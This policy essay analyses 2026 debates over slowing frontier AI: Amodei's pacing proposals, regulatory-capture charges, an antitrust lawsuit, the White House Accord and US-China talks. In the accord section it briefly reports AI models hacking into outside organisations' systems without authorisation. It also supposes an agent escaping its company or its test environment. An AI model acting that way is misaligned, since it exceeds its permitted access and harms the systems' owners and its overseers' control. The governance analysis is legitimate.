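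Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one he wants in law, which roughly fits the view that a company can accept some restraint alone and much more if its competitors do the same. The six-week delay is probably a bigger sacrifice. Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic's lead were three months, it would be giving up nearly half of it. Investors did not seem alarmed, since the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading.

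On the day he announced a delay in training and a pause in releases, Amodei repeated that stopping or pausing AI development, meaning a general halt, was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

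This can be reconciled with the company's reasoning in February, although it seems to contradict it. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause then because less careful rivals would take over if it stopped. But a careful company at the frontier does some good only if care can make the technology safe. If it can't, the company has no reason to stay. Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's safety leaders, had said in September, however, that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Unless Anthropic settles in advance what evidence would persuade it to stop, the bracket only expresses good intentions.

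### What counts as regulatory capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries seek to use the state's power to forbid and compel for their own benefit. They may want subsidies, fixed prices, barriers to new competitors or restrictions on substitute products. They often succeed because a rule that costs each consumer a few dollars can be worth millions to each firm, so the firms lobby hard and the consumers hardly notice. Stigler's examples included limits on truck weights, which helped railways.

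Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained the role of moral arguments in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers benefited from these laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass laws that also enriched the bootleggers, and the two groups did not have to conspire or even meet.

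Yandle's Baptists were sincere, so Amodei's sincerity would not disprove the charge against him. He could also be a Baptist and a bootlegger at once. But a law can be worth having even if somebody profits from it, and a bootlegger's support is little evidence of whether Sunday drinking is harmful. Testing the charge requires looking at how the rules would affect competition and whether they go further than the danger justifies.

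### Who would pay, and who would be exempt

In August 2026, before either essay, Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a reply to the investor Gavin Baker on X. He said the company tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller competitors. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. He also said Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047. Lawfare has described him as repeatedly stressing that rules should spare small companies that are not at the frontier.

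A startup building a medical chatbot would therefore pay nothing under the November outline. The outline exempts nearly all startups, which someone trying to keep them out of the market would not do. That is a good answer to the simplest version of the charge, that regulation drives out small companies because only large ones can afford lawyers.

The answer is weaker for companies just behind the leaders. Suppose that auditors, evaluators and security cost each covered company $100 million a year, an invented figure. Anthropic had reached revenue of $65 billion a year by August (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*), so it would pay about 0.15 percent of its revenue. A company with frontier ambitions and revenue of $1 billion a year would pay 10 percent.

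A speed limit works differently because it delays companies. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival and both are advancing at the same speed. If a rule halves the speed of both, the rival needs six months to reach Anthropic's present position, so Anthropic's lead in time doubles. If the rule halves only Anthropic's speed, the rival catches up in six months.

In August Amodei said that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would hold back "the very best models" without constraining those catching up. That would hurt the leader, but the November outline also covers companies near the frontier, so it could protect Anthropic from its closest rivals, depending on how the law defines "near". Amodei also wrote in his September essay that pacing need not involve "sacrificing commercial advantage". Legislators could reduce any protection for Anthropic by making the waiting period longer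 for a company that is further ahead.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory testing for models above a threshold of computing power. The government could block dangerous releases, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. As with OpenAI's 2023 licensing proposal, a challenger that grew past a fixed threshold would face requirements the leader had already met. A threshold that rose with the frontier would be fairer to challengers, but it would let developers below it reach dangerous capabilities without a test.

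### Open models and the stock listing

The charge is most plausible in the case of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic does not release its main models this way, and open models compete with it on price. Amodei says the right rules would still allow open models, and that his version of pacing would help them catch up. He also supports testing them as they approach the frontier.

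That test could be much harder for an open model to pass. A company that keeps its weights private can fix a dangerous model by adding a misuse classifier or refusing certain customers. A developer that publishes the weights has no such control, because users can remove the safeguards. If testers judge the model with its safeguards removed, an open model might fail where an equally capable closed one passes. This would restrict a substitute product in the way Stigler described, but the testers would also be right about the difference in risk. Anthropic would gain from the restriction, but whether it is justified depends on how dangerous the capability is.

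Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, whose companies publish many of the best open models. This would burden Anthropic less than any of his other proposals, because it would slow competitors without slowing Anthropic at all.

Amodei made the September call while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and warnings about a product's enormous power can attract investors. But he also told investors that the company should develop that product more slowly, and he asked for rules that would let outsiders block it. A company interested only in its share price could have said something safer. Anthropic announced the costlier measures after the listing, so nobody can tell from its September plans how much investors would have minded those measures beforehand.

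### Sacks and Karpf

The August exchange began when Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei say "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called this "complete and utter nonsense". David Sacks, a cohost of the podcast, pointed out that Amodei had not directly denied it. Baker then shifted to the weaker claim that serious people found the story believable because it matched Amodei's public messages. The quotation is poor evidence because it is second-hand and the company denies it, and the fact that it fits Amodei's reputation doesn't make it more reliable.

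Amodei replied to Baker that regulation can spread power as well as concentrate it. He compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than a mob does. In his view, AI concentrates power anyway, because training the best models takes so much computing power. Open models help only somewhat, since whoever has the most chips can still make the most use of those models.

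Sacks rejected Amodei's idea, calling it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that models would queue for approval while China carried on. In his summary, Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute" and Sacks thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, but conceded that large chains find compliance easier. Restaurants are a generous comparison, though, because a city can support thousands of them and the world has so far supported only a few frontier AI companies.

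After the September essay, Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks said the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it". Sacks objected to the approval process they wanted from the government and to the suspension of antitrust law they wanted "so you can form a cartel". He preferred to rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker.

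Liability is a reasonable tool for harms a company can pay for. It works badly for the disasters Amodei describes, because no company can pay more in damages than it is worth, and nobody can sue after human extinction. A company will therefore take less care than it should to avoid a small chance of an unlimited loss. The more immediate problem with Sacks's other suggestion is that an agreement among competitors not to build something may be illegal without the exemption he wants to refuse them.

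Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks Amodei would leave the industry too free. Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says, but complains that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that he could revise them whenever they got in the way. For example, Amodei wants the government to require testing practices that Anthropic already follows. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but it applies to any company that adopts a precaution before asking others to match it, and it would be unreasonable to distrust every such company.

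Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". His evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares. Karpf would rather have the existing authorities use their powers, and he cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

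Sacks and Karpf both distrust METR, the organisation that Amodei named as a possible evaluator. Karpf argues that pay would compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects an evaluator who works in the same office, does similar work and earns a fifth as much to apply for one eventually. He argues that higher pay from Anthropic's funders would also undermine the evaluator's independence. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud the auditor failed to stop. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who wrote that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

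Karpf was writing in September about a voluntary promise. The November outline meets part of his objection, because Anthropic could not dismiss evaluators whom the law required it to admit. Karpf notes that banking supervisors have this protection. Evaluators might still hope for a job at the company, a familiar problem in banking too. A levy on all frontier companies could pay the evaluators' salaries, and a ban on joining a company soon after evaluating it would also help.

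### Where the political money goes

Donations are another way to check what companies say they want. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on model testing and job losses. In February the company had already announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports politicians who favour AI safeguards. The gift shows a preference, but it was a small sacrifice, equal to about three hours' revenue at the rate Anthropic had reached by August.

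The other side had much more money. Leading the Future, a political action committee that wants light national rules in place of separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among its main backers. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into committees of its own. These figures are early commitments, not final totals, for a campaign that ran until the November 2026 midterm elections.

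Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a transparency law for frontier AI. Amodei lists the act among the laws Anthropic supported, so Anthropic's spending is consistent with its stated position on this law.

OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for federal rules that would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones, an approach it called "reverse federalism", according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Brockman gave his money personally, and he could have opposed a state law while wanting a federal version of it. But he had also co-written OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international agency with the power to inspect AI companies. Unless he had changed his mind, that proposal is hard to reconcile with helping to fund a campaign against the sponsor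 of a much milder law.

Anthropic's donations suggest that its support for regulation is not only for show, but they do not clear it of the charge of regulatory capture. A company would pay for a rule that would damage its rivals as well as for one it sincerely thought necessary.

### Why companies may not simply agree

One step Amodei calls for, coordination among companies, is risky under American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements between direct competitors. Two companies that would both rather slow down, but fear that the other will race, are in much the same position as two companies that would both rather raise prices but fear being undercut. In each case, both companies do better if they agree. A price agreement harms customers, while a safety agreement may benefit everyone,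 but a judge can't tell them apart by how willing the companies are to agree.

Some kinds of cooperation between AI companies carry much less antitrust risk than others. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) discusses joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources, and warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even beneficial cooperation. Exchanging methods for detecting a deceptive model doesn't obviously make any company's product worse, whereas a joint limit on how fast models improve is closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

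In September Amodei asked the US government to mediate such talks or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would let competitors coordinate in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Limiting the waiver to named topics, having an official in the room and publishing the minutes would address some of this suspicion. Suspicion would be much more warranted if the waiver also covered release dates and the speed of research.

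### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They allege in *Buist v. Anthropic* that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly. They want to represent subscribers nationwide, and are asking for an injunction and damages of three times whatever the alleged agreement cost them.

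*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, rather than the secret emails lawyers usually look for in a price-fixing case. The plaintiffs allege that the companies made their agreement in the open, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

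Amodei's request for a waiver is central to their case. They treat it as a sign that the companies knew coordination might be illegal. They treat Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as a sign that the companies went ahead anyway. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Regulators should want companies to ask whether a plan is lawful, and this argument could discourage them from asking.

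The plaintiffs also cite *Pacing the Frontier*, because executives of three of the companies had signed its sentence about competitive pressure. The signers were asking the government for help, but less than two months later lawyers were using their words as evidence against their employers, which few of the engineers who signed are likely to have expected.

The claimed injury is unusual because no subscription price rose. The plaintiffs argue that customers pay for a stream of improvements as well as for today's model. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth only $18, each customer would lose $2 a month and could claim three times that, or $6. They concede that no effect on the products had appeared yet, because the alleged agreement was only days old and models take months to develop, but they say the agreement had already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release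 models.

The defendants' best reply is probably that they never agreed on a speed. "Dario is right" is an opinion, and Altman's clearest promise was to let evaluators in. Competitors may also legally act alike if each decides independently. Lehane's confirmation is more awkward for the defendants, and much depends on what the companies discussed in those weeks. Comparing safety tests would give them little to fear, but comparing release schedules would make the case against them much stronger.

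AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down would be unwise to rely on good intentions as a legal defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from bidding competitively, arguing that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors could not defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful, and that such arguments should be made to Congress. An AI company that says competition makes AI dangerous is making a very similar argument.

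Companies may, however, jointly ask Congress for a law that restrains them all, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to that or to a request for an exemption. Competitors would not need an agreement with each other to obey a speed limit set by statute, and Anthropic would not need one to delay on its own. Amodei's November proposals consist almost entirely of legislation and unilateral action. In September his second step called on companies to coordinate, but when he restated it in November, he wrote of "democratic governments and industry" working together. He may have changed the wording because of the lawsuit or because he was now writing about laws, but the newer version is much easier to defend in court.

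When Levine updated the account on 3 October, the court had not certified a class and none of the four companies had responded to the complaint. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the other companies' responses on 15 October. The court has scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

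## The White House Accord and other government answers, autumn 2026

Dario Amodei wanted governments to help AI companies slow down, but President Donald Trump rejected the idea within a day. When reporters asked him about it in Doonbeg, Ireland, on 13 September 2026, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On 29 September, he signed a safety accord with six technology companies. The accord includes outside audits, though in a weaker form than Amodei had asked for, and has no measures that would slow AI development.

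### Trump's answer

Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails", but complained that unnamed "negative forces" were raising the subject and warning of things that he said wouldn't happen. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, pointed out that the call had come from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which together build most of the models the United States is using in its race with China. Trump gave no reason to think that he knew more about the danger than the companies did, though being good at building AI doesn't make a company good at predicting disasters.

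Trump had made up his mind before Amodei's essay appeared. Three days before the Doonbeg remarks, he dismissed fears of extinction outright as he left Dallas. On 14 September he wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News (*Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). The title of Basu (2026), *I am the Hoax Buster*, comes from Trump's description of himself. Also on 14 September, Trump telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who took the call on stage. Trump said the push for a slowdown was politically motivated, and Huang played down the risks too, according to a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (Xiao Yu, 2026, *White House technology adviser attacks US AI giants*).

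Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made a more conventional argument, telling CNN that he opposed a moratorium because China would overtake the United States, and that he would rather have the companies take the lead on safety. But Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, and his essay explicitly ruled out halting training. Johnson's point about China applies less strongly to a slowdown, because a company that slows down can adjust its speed to what its rivals are doing.

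### Sacks: slow down, but ask for nothing

David Sacks explained the administration's position most fully. He was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which makes no rules. "I don't see what you see in the lab," he wrote to Amodei and Sam Altman. He supported their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

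He would not give them an antitrust waiver or a government approval process in return. In a Bloomberg interview on 14 September, he said that making a safe product was a basic obligation and that the companies seemed to be bargaining over it. He also agreed with Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that companies releasing unsafe models could face civil or even criminal cases.

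Constantin reports that Sacks objected in particular to an approval process that would supersede product liability. This could happen under American law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred patients from bringing many kinds of lawsuit under state law. But the court was applying a clause that Congress had put in the medical device statute. Congress could leave such a clause out of an AI law, or specify that approval does not protect a company from lawsuits. Sacks therefore had a good reason to oppose some approval regimes, but not all.

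Sacks also accused the companies of having a selfish motive, since they "face massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. He may well be right, but if so, liability is making them more careful, as he wants, and their motives hardly matter. The accusation is harder to reconcile with his claim in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that "this is becoming a panic", because a company has massive exposure only if such an attack is reasonably likely. Perhaps Sacks takes cyberattacks seriously and thinks the rest of the alarm is exaggerated.

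Sacks called the AI industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. This supports his argument in one way, because two companies that dominate a field can slow it down without anyone's help. But an agreement between two dominant companies would look worse to an antitrust court. The description is also hard to reconcile with Johnson's worry, since two American companies that far ahead would have some time before China caught up.

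Xiao Yu reports that Sacks still thought standards for transparency and auditing were a good idea, provided the auditors were independent of all AI companies. Amodei said he wanted something similar from outside evaluators, but Sacks distrusted METR, the evaluator Amodei had in mind.

### Was the alarm orchestrated?

Sacks suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off the September debate, was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). The suspicion is understandable because Amodei published a detailed plan only four days after Coxon resigned, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

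Both facts suggest that the companies were preparing something, but neither connects Coxon to it. No message or witness making that connection seems to have been found. Amodei could have had a draft ready and opportunistically published it when the public was paying attention, without Coxon's cooperation.

The details of the resignation also make a plot less likely. Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, and he attacked the company while it was preparing to go public. Anthropic would probably have asked him to soften his criticism if it had arranged his departure.

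### The accord, provision by provision

Trump and six company executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Altman gave the keynote at OpenAI's developer event that day.

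"Super Intelligence" here is just Trump's new name for AI. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The accord therefore applies to the frontier models that companies are training and selling now, and has no special rules for AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything.

The accord is one page long and titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord's central principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories commit to four layers of controls and audits.

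The most basic layer is internal controls. Companies are to monitor what their models can do, and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. Monitoring before release is worthwhile because the summer's break-ins happened during testing. The areas named are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They do not include AI that automates AI research, the July signers' main worry, although the phrase "areas like" leaves room for it.

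Companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the only part of the accord that requires a result, and three of the six signatories had recently failed to meet it. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. The companies do not promise to stop using a model that does this again, and they set no capability level at which they would have to stop training.

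A separate internal team is to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed. Large companies have long managed financial risk this way, with internal auditors checking on the managers who run the business. How much this arrangement achieves depends on what the team can do when managers disagree with it. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, companies should "empower" the team, but the team gets no authority to delay a release.

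Next, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the companies themselves decide what the controls are intended to do. If a company decides to test its models for hacking once a month, it can pass once the auditor confirms that the tests take place every month, even if a model could break out of its test environment in an afternoon. To catch that, the auditor would have to judge whether monthly tests are enough, and the accord does not clearly make that judgement part of the assessment.

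TechSpot adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. Even an honest evaluator can have a reason to please a company that could hire someone else next year. With these terms, the accord seems to fall short even of what Sacks wanted two weeks earlier.

The last layer is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal teams and outside auditors and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find. This gives auditors someone above the chief executive to complain to. It is likely to work less well at companies like Meta, where Zuckerberg has long controlled most of the shareholder votes and so can replace directors who get in his way. Directors at every company also have to consider its financial interests. Altman seemed to recognise a similar problem when he said that OpenAI would delay selling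 shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The board would be separate from the companies' committees, and he did not say who would sit on it. If it had legal powers, it could matter more than anything in the accord.

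### What "morally binding" leaves out

The accord creates no new legal duties and mentions no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and compared it to a constitution, though a constitution has courts to enforce it. Without public findings, outsiders would struggle to discover a breach, so even a company's reputation might not suffer.

The promises could still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive customers, and has often treated a broken public promise, such as one in a privacy policy, as deception. Investors can sue over misleading statements. But words like "robust" make such cases difficult, since a company can defend almost any set of controls that way. The commission may also be unwilling to sue, since the president who appoints its members has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

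In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made similar voluntary promises to Joe Biden's White House, including outside testing of their models. Jackson cites an estimate that companies have kept only about half of such promises. The 2026 accord improves on the earlier one by involving company boards and explicitly covering training, but a company that finds the controls too expensive can still drop them without breaking the law.

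The signatories suggested only that turning their commitments into "laws or regulations" might eventually make sense. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the administration as considering this step, while Basu calls the reference to it vague.

### Compared with what the insiders wanted

The table compares the accord with the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei's September essay. Amodei proposed his legislation two months after the signing.

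| What insiders asked for | Who asked | What the accord contains |
|---|---|---|
| An international effort to build tools for pacing AI | July signers | Nothing; all six companies are American |
| A focus on automated AI development | July signers | No explicit mention |
| The option to buy time | July signers | No mechanism for a delay |
| Limits on the rate of progress | Amodei | None |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Amodei | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
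| Evaluators who report incidents | Amodei | Reports to a committee of the company's own board |
| Common safety standards | Amodei | Regular meetings to establish standards and best practices |
| A narrow antitrust waiver | Amodei | None |
| Agreements with other governments, including China's | Amodei | None |

The July signers had asked for US government support and got essentially nothing they wanted, since the companies make all the promises in the accord. Amodei did somewhat better. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit embedded evaluators, and the accord's terms on that point were weaker than their offers. Its main contribution was to bring in Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia, at least for a weaker kind of audit.

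Huang had opposed Amodei's call to slow down, but he was able to sign the same page as Amodei because it contains nothing about speed.

The regular meetings may be both the most useful provision for Amodei and the riskiest. Eleven days before the signing, subscribers sued four of the companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down. A president's approval does not make an agreement between competitors legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and tolerated their scheme to prop up prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because only Congress could grant it.

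Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start", and that by working with Trump "we can win safely". Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text fits Sacks's account better, since it makes each company responsible for its own technology and includes no waiver or approval process. Amodei signed it without any commitment that stronger measures would follow.

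### What prompted the accord

Trump's remarks at Doonbeg were a direct answer to the chief executives, because reporters had asked him about them. His reasons for holding the White House meeting are less clear. Free Press Journal places the meeting after the executives' suggestions to slow down. A Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post pointed to the hacking incidents, local opposition to data centres and the midterm elections on 3 November. These are journalists' explanations, and the participants gave more general ones. Trump called the accord "a form of protection", and Zuckerberg said it was meant to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy.

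Neither man appears to have credited Coxon or the July signers. The accord's promise that models will not hack other systems closely matches the summer's incidents, but nothing in the accord corresponds to the July signers' request for pacing tools, so the incidents probably influenced the text more than the petition did. The insiders may have helped bring about the meeting, but its timing, soon after they spoke, is not enough to show that they did.

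### Talks with China

International cooperation was central to the July request, and two meetings between the American and Chinese governments touched on it. After a September summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. TechSpot described the channel as a proposal for the two countries to start warning each other about dangerous incidents.

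A warning could matter a great deal if an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked computers in China. Without one, Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack by the US government and retaliate. For much the same reason, the United States and the Soviet Union made a legally binding agreement in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Nothing announced in September suggests that the AI channel is legally binding.

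An incident channel would also do little to slow AI development. Each government would report only the accidents it knew about and was willing to admit. A secret training run that went as planned would produce no incident to report, so governments would still need inspections or some other way to monitor chips to catch each other breaking a limit on the pace of development.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

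Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. It is therefore weaker than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons, which both governments included in their published accounts. Bessent's version covers far more, since armies use software to help make thousands of minor decisions. But the two governments could easily disagree later about what they had promised, because "involved" might mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switched the system on.

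In September Trump blamed "negative forces" for bringing up guardrails, but two months later he told reporters that he and Xi wanted some. It is not clear that the insiders changed his mind. No American or Chinese official seems to have mentioned them in connection with the talks, and Trump had said even at Doonbeg that guardrails were possible. Each government also had its own reasons to worry about the other's military AI. The most specific subject of the November talks was human control over weapons, which the July signers had not asked for.

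### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposal comes closer to the signers' concerns. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek what Burnham calls a Manchester Compact. His office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

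The G20 has a large advantage over a group of friendly democracies because it includes both the United States and China. But its members work by consensus, so either country could block any wording it disliked. G20 declarations are also not legally binding. The compact could still establish common standards for reporting incidents, which governments could later write into their own laws. It does not appear to limit the speed of development.

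*Business Quarter* reported in December that Burnham had also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. His preference is understandable, because a strict British law would do little to restrain companies that train their models elsewhere. But Britain is therefore putting off a binding law it could pass alone while it negotiates a non-binding agreement that depends on 18 other countries and two regional unions.

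Burnham's warning about self-improvement resembles those in the July statement and Anthropic's June paper. Amodei published his proposals for legislation on the day Burnham spoke. But many researchers outside the companies had expressed the same fear for years, and Burnham does not seem to have named the company signers as the reason for the proposal.

### Congress

In mid-September, Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive on AI, and thought significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident. Members of both parties were moving towards narrower rules on transparency and auditing, the area where Sacks was also willing to accept regulation.

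Senator Bernie Sanders is the clearest example of a legislator using the insiders' words, which he did in his August letter to three chief executives and in his September argument for legislation. But the bill he promised, which includes a pause and a ban on superintelligence, would go much further than what the July signers requested.

The insiders' influence on other proposals is hard to establish, and some proposals came too early to be responses to the July statement. Khan dates the draft of the bipartisan Great American AI Act to early June, about eight weeks before the statement, and the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI innovation and security in the same week as the draft. Senator Chuck Grassley's whistleblower bill is older still, though it addresses the problems that OpenAI's former staff had raised in 2024.

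Bills often begin with "findings", which record Congress's reasons for acting. A citation of *Pacing the Frontier* in an AI bill's findings would be much better evidence of influence than timing alone. No bill introduced by early December appears to include one.

### Which measures bind anyone

The accord, the talks with China and the British proposal do not legally oblige any company to slow down, admit an inspector or report an incident. Trump signed one binding document on the day of the accord, an executive order directing federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He also asked Congress to write the new name into law.

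The US government had stronger tools, and had used them earlier in the year to make Anthropic suspend two models and OpenAI delay a release. The administration's preference for self-policing in September was therefore a political choice, and it could choose differently if another incident frightened it enough.

The EU will soon have a binding law close to Sacks's preferred remedy. Constantin notes that from 9 December, EU law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. A person harmed by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless. Companies cannot make such claims, so the law would not help a business whose systems a runaway agent had hacked. The EU adopted the law in 2024, so it is not a response to the events of 2026.

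## What a signature from inside the industry tells a government

An official who receives a petition from AI company staff has to judge whether the signers are sincere and whether they are right. The number of signers is a poor guide to either, because it depends heavily on what the petition asks for and perhaps even more on what the signers' employers think of the petition.

### The cases side by side

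The counts below cover people who worked at a frontier company when they signed, except where the table mentions former staff. The lists date from different times, so small differences between the counts mean little.

| Text or act | Request | Company signers | Cost to them | Employers' response | Governments' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months | About seven from DeepMind, no executives | Some, since few colleagues joined them | Noncommittal | No pause |
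| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None in particular | At least 108, with three chief executives | Very low | Leaders signed | Quotation in speeches |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | Voluntary promises not to silence critics | 13 current and former staff, 6 of them anonymous | Possibly jobs or equity | OpenAI praised debate but did not accept the demands | California later met some of them |
| SB 1047 letter, September 2024 | A binding state law | Over 100 current and former staff | Moderate at companies opposing the bill | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill | Veto |
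| Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement with enforcement | 33 at three companies, with OpenAI's chief scientist | Low | Silence | No agreement so far |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition | 15, no leaders | Some career risk | No direct reply | One senator promised a bill |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for a slowdown | Over 1,300, with one large company's chief executive | Low | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | No pacing tools |
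| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | A coordinated slowdown | One researcher | Job and unvested shares | Amodei largely agreed | Sacks alleged a plot |
| Amodei's essays, autumn 2026 | Binding speed limits, by November | One chief executive | A delayed model | Altman and Musk agreed in general terms | Trump rejected a slowdown |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | A voluntary pledge | Six company leaders | Very low | Companies joined | Presidential support, no law |

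Stronger requests tended to get fewer and less senior signers. Fifteen employees and no leaders signed the call for a prohibition, while the chief executives of three companies signed a warning that made no specific request.

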